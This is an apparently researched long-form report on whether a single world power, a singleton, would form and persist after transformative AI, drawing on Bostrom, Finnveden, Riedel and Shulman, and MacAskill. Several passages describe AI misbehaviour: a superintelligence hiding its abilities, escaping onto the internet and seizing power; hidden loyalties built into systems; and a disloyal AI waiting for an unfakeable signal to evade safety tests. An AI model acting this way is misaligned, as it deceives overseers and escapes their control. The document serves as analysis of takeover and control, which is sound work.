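# Whether a Singleton Is a Stable Endpoint for Civilization after Transformative AI

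## What a singleton is and what would make it a stable endpoint

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level and no rival able to challenge it. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. In a multipolar world, by contrast, several independent powers exist and none can overrule all the others. Humanity has always lived in a multipolar world, and writers on the long-term future disagree about whether it always will.

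Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can disobey, change sides or grow old. Transformative AI is AI able to do most of the work that people do, and so change the economy and the balance of power as deeply as the industrial revolution did. It might make surveillance, enforcement and administration cheap enough for one power to take control of the world and keep it.

### The definition

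In Bostrom's definition, the agency at the top of a singleton has two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The agency could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine, one that far surpasses people at practically every intellectual task, would also qualify if nobody could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would a human mind that moved onto a computer, grew superintelligent through enhancement and took over the world.

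Some of Bostrom's examples of a singleton have no ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to accept the same basic values, he would count them together as one agency. He also describes a self-enforcing moral code that requires followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough agents follow the code and can monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders lose by not joining, so they join out of self-interest until the code is universal. Bostrom adds that the code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole of world society. A universal taboo on murder would presumably fall short. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on the term describes the requirement as humanity behaving "roughly like a coherent agent".

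According to Bostrom, these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems. An arms race is the clearest example. Each side would be better off if all sides stopped, but none can safely stop alone. A singleton could make them all stop together, which nobody can do in a world of independent powers.

A government that ruled the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations lay within reach. But the universe could hold many singletons at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. Whether a government qualifies therefore depends on transport and weapons as well as politics. A world government could stop being a singleton without any change in its own institutions if a settlement on Mars became able to defend itself.

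A singleton can be as varied internally as a liberal democracy, with an enormous number of independent agents pursuing their own goals, and its inhabitants or their representatives may decide what it does. LessWrong's wiki entry *Singleton* adds that this variety would operate within strict limits. Bostrom imagines a machine that only enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and that people would hardly notice. Someone living under it might encounter less government day to day than most people do now. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton must behave like a large human bureaucracy, though some would.

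A singleton also differs from a hegemon, in the ordinary sense of a leading state with surviving rivals. Suppose one country produces half the world's output and has by far the largest army, while a smaller country has enough nuclear weapons to destroy the larger one's cities. The larger country will win most disputes, but it cannot tax the smaller one, redraw its borders or prevent it from arming further, so the world remains multipolar. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill's essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses "global hegemon" more broadly, to mean a single dominant country or company, a dominant coalition of allies or a global government. His claims about hegemons apply to singletons only where no rival can resist the hegemon.

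The phrase "able to prevent any threat" in the definition is ambiguous about time. If it covers threats at any future time, then a singleton lasts by definition unless it chooses to step down, and the only open question is whether anything ever meets that standard. Bostrom evidently means a power that the agency holds at a given time, because he treats the permanence of a singleton as a separate matter and claims only that it "might be perpetually stable". This report follows that weaker reading, under which a singleton could have no equal today and collapse in three hundred years, or could give up power it was able to keep.

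### The singleton hypothesis and lock-in

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls its truth an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not. The hypothesis sets no date, so no number of centuries without a singleton could refute it. It also concerns intelligent life in general, so a singleton made up entirely of machines would confirm it. In support, he cites the historical trend towards larger political units, the pressure of coordination problems and several technologies, including AI, surveillance, reliable lie detection and molecular nanotechnology. He notes that cryptography works against singletons, at least those that rely on strong central control.

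Later writers discuss permanence under the term lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out, and only a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilizations like ours but still has to treat the weather and the genes of future people as chance. The paper's examples include human extinction and a wave of colonization in which many independent groups leave in different directions, making global coordination permanently impossible.

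The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilization's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this definition because it is unclear for whom the change would be impossible. A government of AI systems built to dislike a certain change might be able to make it but never do so. MacAskill considers their definition the best he knows. He points out that it gives no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of lasting influence, since "notable" and "significantly" come in degrees, and that a feature can lock in long before it appears. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligence, the system of government might change a great deal in either case, but which country won could still affect the eventual outcome.

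A singleton can therefore form without lock-in. A world dictator might reflect for decades, change their mind and hand power back, leaving much about the future open. Lock-in could also happen without a singleton, if the values of the powerful became fixed across a hundred independent states.

### Forming, lasting and returning

The claim that civilization will end up as a singleton can mean that a singleton will form at some point, that it will last once formed, or that the world would return to one if it broke up. People often conflate these claims, but an argument for one may not support the others. For example, a sudden technological lead might create a singleton without giving it any way to outlast its founder, and perfect surveillance might preserve a singleton that only a freak accident could have created. This report uses "stable attractor" to mean a state that a system tends to enter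 from many starting points and tends to stay in or return to, so calling a singleton a stable attractor asserts all three claims.

*Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) comes close to claiming that a singleton is a stable endpoint. Alexander Wendt, a scholar of international relations, argues that the international system develops towards a world state, which he defines as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. In his account, individuals and groups struggle for recognition, and war grows more destructive as states compete. Together these pressures push states towards a common identity and then a common government. He compares the process to an embryo becoming an adult, which happens in many small steps and can fail through disease or death but has a direction throughout. Setbacks may block the process for long periods. He guesses that a world state will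 emerge within 100 to 200 years, though he says the theory does not depend on this figure.

Wendt's argument does not rely on AI, and his world state would be a singleton only if no independent power existed off the Earth. His argument is useful here because he names two rival candidates for the stable end-state. Kant expected history to end in a peaceful federation of republics that kept their sovereignty, and Hegel expected it to end in a world of separate states for which war remained legitimate. Wendt has to show that both are unstable before he can call a world state inevitable. Vaughn Shannon denied that he had shown this, appealing to human agency, and Wendt answered him in their 2005 exchange, *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*.

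### A model with two states

A little arithmetic shows how the claims fit together. Suppose the world is always either multipolar or a singleton. Let *f* be the chance per century that a multipolar world turns into a singleton, and *b* the chance per century that a singleton breaks up. Over a long enough time the moves in each direction must balance. If *p* is the share of time that the world spends under a singleton, then *p* × *b* = (1 − *p*) × *f*, and so

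*p* = *f* / (*f* + *b*).

The table keeps *f* at 1% and varies *b*, starting from a multipolar world. The numbers are illustrations. Nobody has measured either rate.

| Break-up rate per century | Average life of a singleton | Chance of a singleton after 1,000 years | Chance after 10,000 years | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 years | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 9% | 43% | 50% |
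| 0.01% | 1,000,000 years | 10% | 63% | 99% |

Formation is equally likely in every row, yet the long-run share ranges from 9% to 99%. A singleton can dominate the long run even if it is very unlikely to form in any given century, as long as it is far less likely to break. The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so with *f* at 0.1% and *b* at 1% it is again about 9%. The table also shows that an observer who found the world still multipolar in the year 3000 would have learned almost nothing about which row was true.

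The formula assumes that a singleton forms as easily the second time as the first, which may not hold. People who lived through the collapse of a bad world government might be determined never to allow another, or the old government's surviving machinery might make a new one easy to assemble. If the two rates differ, the long-run share depends on the rate at which singletons re-form, and the rate of first formation affects only how long the cycle takes to begin.

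The other assumption is that *b* stays constant. With a constant *b* above zero, every singleton eventually breaks up. Bostrom points out in *The Future of Humanity* that a civilization cycling between collapse and recovery will leave that pattern with probability one unless its chance of leaving falls to zero fast enough. The same mathematics applies to a singleton, which can last forever only if *b* falls fast enough. If the break-up rate starts at 10% and halves every century, the singleton has about an 81% chance of never breaking up. If the rate is instead 10% divided by the number of the century, so that it falls to 5% in the second and 3.3% in the third, the singleton is still certain to break up eventually. MacAskill thinks rulers could achieve the faster decline by using ten secure years to arrange twenty more, and those twenty to arrange forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

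### Rival permanent states

In the two-state model the multipolar world is only ever a waiting room, since nothing but a singleton can follow it. That builds in much of the conclusion. A multipolar world might itself become permanent, for instance if star systems proved so easy to defend that their first owners could never lose them. Intelligent life might also die out. Suppose, then, that a singleton, a permanent division and extinction are each inescapable, and that an unsettled multipolar world falls into them at rates of *s*, *m* and *x* per century. The world is certain to settle eventually. In whichever century it does, the chance that it settles into a singleton is

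*s* / (*s* + *m* + *x*).

If *s* is 1%, *m* is 2% and *x* is 1%, again for illustration, the chance is 25% and the average wait is 25 centuries. Dividing all the rates by ten would make the wait ten times longer but leave the chance at 25%.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that if society has some fixed probability of entering a stable state each year, we should expect it to end up in one eventually. MacAskill similarly compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, although the ball always comes to rest in some slot. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't favor a singleton over other stable states, because it applies equally to extinction and to the scattering of independent colonies.

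An AI that killed everyone and then ruled alone would be both a case of human extinction and a singleton, since a singleton need not include any human civilization. Here it counts under *s*, and *x* covers only the end of intelligent life on Earth. Even that may not be permanent. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilization. Under Bostrom's wording, that species could still form a singleton.

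Every candidate endpoint also has to be judged by the same standard of permanence. Suppose that division and extinction are inescapable, while a singleton has a break-up rate of 0.01% per century. Each break-up gives the world another chance to fall into a state it can never leave, so the world is certain to end up divided or extinct eventually, even though it was a singleton 99% of the time in the two-state model with the same break-up rate. The singleton would still last a million years on average. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the term "lock-in" even for values that last millions of years but not forever, and a singleton with a slightly lower break-up rate would meet that kind of standard.

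Transformative AI could raise all of these rates at once. MacAskill expects it to compress the development of many technologies needed for lasting control into years or decades. In the model, multiplying *s*, *m* and *x* by the same factor brings the settlement forward without changing the odds. AI makes a singleton more likely only if it raises *s* by a larger factor than it raises the sum of *m* and *x*. Bostrom's reasons for thinking the hypothesis more likely true than not are mostly reasons to think *s* is high, and they hardly address *m*.

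## The case that one power would come to control the world

Writers who expect a singleton to form describe three ways it could happen. One country, company or AI system might pull so far ahead in technology that nobody could resist it. Rival powers might agree to submit to a common authority. Or a small group might take over a state or company that already leads the world, using AI to do work that once needed thousands of willing people.

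### A technological lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives the most detailed version of the argument that a lead in AI could let one project take control of the world. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether any project gains one depends heavily on the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from human-level machine intelligence to intelligence far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, perhaps without any of them ever being far ahead. A takeoff of intermediate length could lead to either outcome.

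Bostrom thinks even an intermediate takeoff could produce a runaway leader, because progress may accelerate sharply partway through. At first, human engineers do most of the work to improve the system. At a point he calls the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, and each gain in ability then speeds up the next. Suppose a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and another three to reach superintelligence, and its nearest rival starts six months later. The leader finishes in month 12, but the rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. For those three months, the leader has a superintelligence while the rival still relies mainly on its engineers to improve its system. Bostrom thinks this would let the leader disable competing projects and make its control permanent. A six-month lead would not be unusual, since he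 puts the gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union in six strategic technologies at one month to five years.

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill applies similar reasoning to countries and alliances. He expects an intelligence explosion to make capabilities grow super-exponentially, with the growth rate itself rising, so that even a small lead could soon become decisive. Under ordinary exponential growth, if two countries both double their capabilities every year and one is six months ahead, it stays about 1.4 times as capable as the other. But suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The leader is then 1.4 times as capable after one year, and about seven times as capable eleven months later. Capabilities growing this way would become infinite within two years, so the pattern can only hold for a limited period. The leader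 has to turn its lead into control before its own growth slows and the rival catches up.

Rivals can narrow a lead by copying, and a government can tax, break up or confiscate a leading company. Bostrom accepts this but doubts that the leader's difficulties must grow as its lead widens. A follower that has fallen far enough behind may be unable to use the leader's latest discoveries, because they depend on technology the follower has not yet built. The leader can also guard its secrets or sabotage its competitors. If the leader is an AI system, it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe or hire away.

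Many people find this picture unrealistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, disagrees with them but summarizes their objection in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. They argue that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, that one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, and that coalitions will form against whoever is ahead.

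Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the objection more concrete in an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He argued that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became ten thousand times as productive, it would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed that a very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He also thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start stealing everyone else's.

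Another member replied that a project would not need to outproduce the world if it could defeat the world's armies. The group's main example was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, which a few hundred men under Cortés and Pizarro began without a comparable economic base. Others pointed out that the Spanish victory owed much to disease and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war and ending up in charge. The conquest shows that a small force can bring down a large state, but the Spaniards' luck with disease makes it a poor guide to how often a small force would succeed.

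A singleton could still form later even if several powers survived the first takeoff intact. Bostrom imagines that the first superintelligences are emulations (human minds copied into software) that then invent a better kind of AI. With research running thousands or millions of times faster than it does now, a lead of a few days might be enough for one power to win this second race. He notes that the effect disappears if espionage and other forms of copying speed up as much as research does.

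### Whether the leader would use its advantage

A power able to dominate the world might choose not to. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's series *Situational Awareness*, compares the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike, but the American government did neither.

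Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in the 1940s, or could have built one. A member of KatjaGrace's reading group disagreed. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and he guessed that losing a few cities would only have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. If he was right, American restraint at the time is weak evidence of how a state with a real decisive advantage would behave.

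Bostrom argues that most of what restrains human leaders would restrain an AI less. People benefit less from each additional resource, so a state will not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of expanding tenfold. An AI that valued every extra unit of resources equally might take such risks. People also follow moral rules and social roles, which an AI might lack. And they know that revolutions often disappoint the revolutionaries, whereas a superintelligence could better predict the results.

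Conspirators also have reason to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and exclude the rest, thirty-five of the sixty might then exclude the other twenty-five, and so on, which gives each member a reason to uphold the existing rules. An AI that acts as a single agent does not risk being excluded by its own allies in this way.

The last restraint on conquest is the death toll. Conquering the world with nuclear weapons would have meant killing vast numbers of people, but a large enough technological lead might let one country disarm all the others without killing anyone. It might even persuade their populations to give up their weapons voluntarily. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on a scenario of rapid AI progress, also raises the possibility of bloodless regime change. It adds that a country that expects its rival to catch up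 next year must use its advantage now or lose it.

The case is therefore stronger for an AI acting on its own than for a human government with AI at its command. Falling costs and better predictions would tempt both, but voters and laws would still constrain an elected government with a superintelligent adviser, and its leaders might still think it wrong to subjugate other countries. Walker suggests in *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, that the public might not object to an all-powerful AI, since people already seem comfortable with digital monopolies. Comfort with digital monopolies is weak evidence that people would accept a world ruler.

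### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals may not wait to see whether the leader will show restraint. Astral Codex Ten describes a country that learns its enemy will have a decisive weapon next year. The country can surrender or gamble on destroying the programme first.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this incentive in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They accept that a superintelligence could give its owners a monopoly on power if the owners could control it. They argue that rival states would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to success, starting with cyberattacks on its computers and going as far as missile strikes on its data centres. Since every government can foresee this, none can safely bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

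Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, replied in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that such threats only work if states can tell how close their rivals are. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but a breakthrough in algorithms might leave nothing visible to satellites. A state could miss a serious bid for control or attack a harmless project by mistake.

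The problem is worse if takeoff is fast, because the rival may have only weeks to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out. Deterrence also has to work every year, because one successful bid for dominance is enough to create a singleton. If sabotage held every project back for fifty years and then failed, it would only have delayed the singleton. Deterrence makes a singleton less likely in the long run only if the world uses the delay to settle into some other lasting arrangement.

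### Agreement between rivals

A singleton could form without conquest if the main powers came to want a common authority. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom lists coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve, including arms races, a wasteful race to colonize space, and evolutionary competition on Earth. If firms can copy digital workers at will, the most productive kinds will multiply. In the worst case, the population might do nothing but repetitive work, without music, play or friendship, and perhaps without consciousness. A state that tried to protect less productive ways of life might lose out to states that did not, but a singleton could change which traits competition rewards.

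Extreme inequality is another of these problems. One state or small group might get a decisive technology first and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. That group could itself become a singleton, but Bostrom argues that a singleton set up in advance could share the benefits more fairly. He thinks support for one could grow as such problems became more pressing, and that a catastrophe could speed this up, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He also extrapolates from the growth of political organization, from bands to states to international bodies. This is weak evidence that the number of powers will ever fall to one, since the United Nations has grown from 51 member states to 193 and its members have kept their own armies.

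Countries can need an agreement and still fail to reach one. Bostrom notes that they already forgo large gains by failing to cooperate on military spending, overfishing and pollution. Two nuclear rivals might both prefer to disarm, but each fears that the other will keep a secret stockpile. Inspectors could check for one, but they might also be spies.

In 1946, under the Baruch plan, the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly and place nuclear technology under an international agency. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union. Forty years later, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev did not believe him, and pointed out that the Americans were not even willing to share their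 technology for milking cows.

These failures partly reflect what scholars of war call a commitment problem. A government may sincerely make a promise today that it will have good reason to break once it is stronger. A country that expects to fall behind in AI therefore has little reason to trust the leading country's promise to treat it generously later. If the leading country could make a binding promise, both sides might prefer a deal to a race.

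AI could provide that guarantee. Bostrom suggests that rivals could jointly oversee the design of an enforcement agency whose motives they all trusted, and give it enough military strength to overrule any of them. He points out that such an agency would in effect be a singleton. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes a version in which both sides build all their own military and police AI systems to uphold a treaty, and each verifies the other's systems. The army would then refuse to help a president who wanted to break the treaty. This arrangement would create a singleton only if the treaty bound every major power and settled the main questions between them. A treaty that only limited missile numbers would leave the world multipolar, even if AI enforced it perfectly.

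Verification is the main difficulty. MacAskill assumes large advances in interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, that would let each side read the other's systems well enough to know their goals. Bostrom is unsure whether monitoring would become easier overall, since digital minds could design weapons in encrypted systems and leave few physical traces. Reliable lie detectors would help, but Bostrom describes how a leader could beat them. The leader orders subordinates to cheat and to hide it from everyone, including the leader, then has the memory of the order erased and passes the test honestly. States could guard against this by regularly testing officials for any intention to cheat, but the testing would have to start before anyone had set up such a scheme.

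Even with perfect enforcement, the parties would have to agree on how to divide the gains. In Bostrom's example, two people can earn a dollar by cooperating, but each insists on sixty cents, so they earn nothing. AI could make such disputes worse. A negotiator that could make an irrevocable commitment, and prove it, might refuse any deal that gave it less than 99% of the gains. The others could protect themselves by committing first to reject unfair offers. But if two sides commit to incompatible demands, the result may be deadlock or war.

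Bostrom hopes that a shared idea of fairness would give negotiators a natural point of agreement. Parties who could get most of what they wanted from a modest share of resources would also have good reason to accept a guaranteed share rather than risk losing everything in a fight. He sees no clear reason why superintelligent negotiators who would eventually reach a deal would take long to do so. If they failed, one side might win the resulting war and form a singleton, or the conflict might never end.

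### Seizure from within

A world power could also begin with a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a state. One of the main protections against tyranny is that soldiers and officials may refuse to cooperate. Once AI systems can fight and administer, whoever controls them no longer needs those soldiers and officials.

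A head of state might insist that military AI obey them personally instead of the law. Engineers could build hidden loyalties into systems that appeared to serve the public. The leaders of an AI company might keep its best models for themselves and use them for hacking, strategy and weapons design. Any of these schemes would weaken the mutual fear that restrains conspirators in Bostrom's group of a hundred, because a plotter with enough loyal AI systems needs very few human partners.

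A coup gives the plotters only one country, however. A dictator who took over the United States or China would still face the other's nuclear weapons. To form a singleton, the new ruler would have to overpower the remaining states or get them to accept a common authority. As a purely illustrative example, if there were a 20% chance of a coup in the leading state and a 25% chance that the resulting regime would go on to control the world, the chance of a singleton by this route would be only 5%. A coup could raise or lower the country's chance of controlling the world. A ruler with no voters or independent generals to satisfy might be more willing to attack, but a purge of the country's scientists could end its technological lead, and its former allies might join the other side.

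A company would start in a weaker position than a government. Bostrom expects states to nationalize any project on their territory that they think is close to takeoff, and to steal or destroy projects abroad if they can. A company would therefore have to act before its government understood what the company had, or capture the government first. Bostrom thinks officials could miss the danger, and notes that Franklin Roosevelt remained sceptical about the atomic bomb even after the Manhattan Project was running at full scale.

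National borders would matter much less if the AI itself seized power. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, a superintelligent system hides its abilities from its programmers, escapes onto the internet, and acquires money, computers and human helpers, acting openly only once it no longer needs secrecy. Copies of the system could by then be running in many countries, so it could move against all their governments at once instead of conquering the world from a single captured state. But the scenario assumes that the system has no peers when it acts. If other companies or governments had AI systems of similar ability that stayed loyal to them, the rogue system would face armed rivals, just as a human dictator would.

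## The case that a single power, once formed, would last

A power that won control of the world would still have to keep it, and no past empire held its territory for good. *AGI and Lock-in* contains the fullest argument that AI could change this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that advanced AI would let people store their values without losing any detail, and that people could then build institutions out of AI systems that pursue those values until something outside stops them or the values themselves require them to stop. They also claim that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and armed it, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

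Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman start from generous premises. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and they assume that people have learned to align it, or give it the goals they intend. For their third claim, they also assume a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, any number of loyal AI agents, and the aim of keeping its power. They argue that such an institution could last, but discuss only briefly how likely anyone is to build one.

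The argument assumes that AI can be aligned, but human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. A dominant institution could ban competing systems, which would give it time to check its own AI by slow and expensive methods. The AI's goals would also need to match its makers' goals only roughly. An AI that enforced a ban on weapons of mass destruction might disagree with its makers about borderline cases and still stop every flagrant violation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think people could solve this easier problem with enough time and money. If misaligned AI spreads first, they expect it to end up ruling the world, and they do not examine whether its rule would be stable.

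### Why regimes have fallen

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four things that have brought governments down: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favours new values, and internal rebellion.

Foreign intervention is the simplest threat to remove, because a world government has no foreign enemies. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before it lost a world war. Foreigners can also change a country without invading it. Japan had given up almost all its guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853, and its government rearmed in response.

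The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that Soviet communism fell partly because party members saw that people in non-totalitarian societies were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A totalitarian state could try to keep its future leaders from seeing how others live, but Caplan points out in extracts from the chapter on Econlib (2005) that a state cut off from the world falls dangerously behind its rivals. To keep up, it has to expose its next generation of leaders to influences that weaken their belief. A world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals to keep up with and there would be no happier societies for its future leaders to see.

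Caplan thinks that how long a totalitarian regime lasts depends mainly on succession. In a later discussion on Econlib, he says that revolutions select for bloodthirsty, risk-taking true believers, so there is little hope of improvement until the whole founding generation has died. Their successors rose through a settled bureaucracy and may not share their zeal. He concludes that the most dangerous technologies are those that help solve the problem of succession, and that the most dangerous political trend is towards world government.

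Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is much less worried about ageless dictators than Caplan is (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Oxford University’s Dr Anders Sandberg on if dictators could live forever*). *AGI and Lock-in* cites Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, on top of roughly twelve. Most dictators fall to rivals in their own circle before old age can remove them. Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had become immortal, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed both men for its podcast.

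The two estimates are less contradictory than they look. Stalin died in 1953, 65 years before the interview with Sandberg. An 80% chance of surviving that long implies a risk of losing power of about 0.3% a year. A dictator expected to rule for sixteen years would face a risk of about 6% a year and have only a 2% chance of lasting another 65. But Stalin was not an average dictator, since he had already ruled for decades and killed most of his plausible rivals. An average is also a poor guide to the rare ruler who might keep power for a thousand years, and a singleton would need only one such ruler.

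Ageing may already constrain dictators less than it used to. Jacob Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, reports that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average age of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. This may be because people live longer, or because dictators have become better at staying in power.

If Sandberg is right that the inner circle is the greater danger, a dictator gains more from replacing that circle than from living longer. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate his personality closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people's goals are partly selfish, so each copy of a human mind would want its own happiness. Copies of Stalin would presumably each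 want to be in charge. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore put more hope in newly designed AI systems, whose makers could give every copy the same goal and leave out any desire for personal status. Such systems would not age, and no assassin could kill all the copies.

New technology has changed which values succeed. Farming brought larger groups of people together and favoured hierarchy over the more equal customs of earlier societies, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These upheavals would end at technological maturity, when people have invented every major technology. A dominant institution might be secure before then, because a new technology can decide a contest between rivals of similar strength but is unlikely to help a powerless faction overtake an institution that controls nearly everything. AI would also weaken the link between values and success, because an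 AI system could farm or fight equally well for almost any goal.

The remaining threat is rebellion. Some rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, and a regime that gave those jobs to loyal AI would remove that danger. Others defeat the regime even though its supporters fight to the end, which would be impossible if the state were powerful enough relative to the population.

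Most of these remedies depend on AI systems that keep the same goals indefinitely. This requires the institution to preserve a record of the goals and the systems to keep acting on those goals as they learn.

### Storing values without loss

Before writing, people could pass on their values only by word of mouth, and errors crept in with each generation. Writing reduced this problem, but a text covers only the questions its writers thought of. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem created by a new technology. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that future people could store a whole mind instead. This might be an emulation of a human brain, or an AI that had questioned an institution's founders at length about what they meant in thousands of difficult cases. When a new case arose, the institution could start up the stored mind and ask it. MacAskill compares this to a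 Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the Constitution.

A stored mind is a long string of ones and zeros, and hardware faults occasionally flip one of them. Digital error correction repairs these errors. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each digit, compare them regularly, and reset any that disagree with the majority. An error becomes permanent only if most copies of the same digit flip between checks.

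Keeping a few copies of data makes lasting errors very rare. Suppose each digit has a one in a hundred billion chance of flipping on any given day. Over a billion years, a single copy of a digit is almost certain to flip at least once. With three copies and a daily check, an error survives only if two copies of the same digit flip on the same day. In a petabyte of data, which is eight thousand trillion digits, this would happen about 900,000 times in a billion years. With five copies, the chance of even one error in the whole petabyte over that time would be about one in 34,000. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with much less extra storage.

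The stored mind must also be able to think without accumulating errors, because one mistake in a long computation can spoil every step after it. The remedy is to run each step on several pieces of hardware and pass only the most common answer to the next step. The chance of a wrong answer then falls exponentially with the number of repetitions. A computation of *w* steps has *w* chances to go wrong, so to keep the overall risk the same, the chance of error at each step must shrink in proportion to 1/*w*. That takes a number of repetitions proportional to log *w*, which makes the total work proportional to *w* log *w*.

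Suppose that each repetition of a step cuts the chance of an error in that step tenfold, and that the institution will accept a one-in-a-million chance of an error anywhere in the computation. A computation of a million steps then needs 12 repetitions of each step. A computation of a trillion steps is a million times longer but needs 18 repetitions of each step, only 50% more.

All of this assumes that faults occur independently. That is reasonable for small hardware faults, but an earthquake or meteor could destroy every copy in one place. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

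### Keeping the agents faithful

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but a program that runs perfectly can still learn something that changes its goals. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and a new experience can alter any of them. AI systems may be similar. Even a system that stored its goals separately would have to define them using other concepts, whose meaning could shift as it learned more about the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cannot rule out this kind of unintended change, called value drift, in any single system, but they argue that an institution could contain it by giving less power to the systems that have learned the most.

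The main tool against drift is resetting the AI system. A system that does short, routine tasks can return to a tested state after each one, so it never has long to drift. For a difficult decision, the institution can start a copy of the original system, which has had no experiences since its creation. Somebody still has to explain the situation to the copy, and a slanted explanation could mislead it. The institution can reduce this risk by starting many copies, presenting the evidence to each in a different order, and letting them compare their conclusions. If their conclusions depend on the order, something has probably gone wrong.

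Some work needs long experience, so the institution cannot keep resetting the AIs that do it. An AI working as an engineer, for example, may have to think about one problem for years. Copies that spend much less time on the problem could instead approve each new design before anyone used it. They might not understand every detail, but they could block anything obviously dangerous.

The institution could also test its systems in simulated crises. The testers would usually be at least as capable as the system under test, so they could notice any clue that would give the test away. A disloyal system might still wait for a signal that no tester could fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. To guard against this, the institution would have to supervise systems closely whenever they met something they had never faced in testing,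 or read their internal workings well enough to find the hidden intention, which nobody can yet do reliably. Frequent resets and harsh tests might also wrong the AI systems if they can suffer, a problem that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise but do not try to settle.

A majority vote among copies can correct for drift that strikes them at random. Suppose 11 copies judge the same question, and each has a 10% chance of having drifted. If they drift independently, the majority is wrong only when at least six have drifted, which has about a 0.03% chance, or one in 3,400. But if all 11 share one flaw that has a 10% chance of showing itself, the majority has a 10% chance of being wrong, and adding more copies with the same flaw would not reduce that chance.

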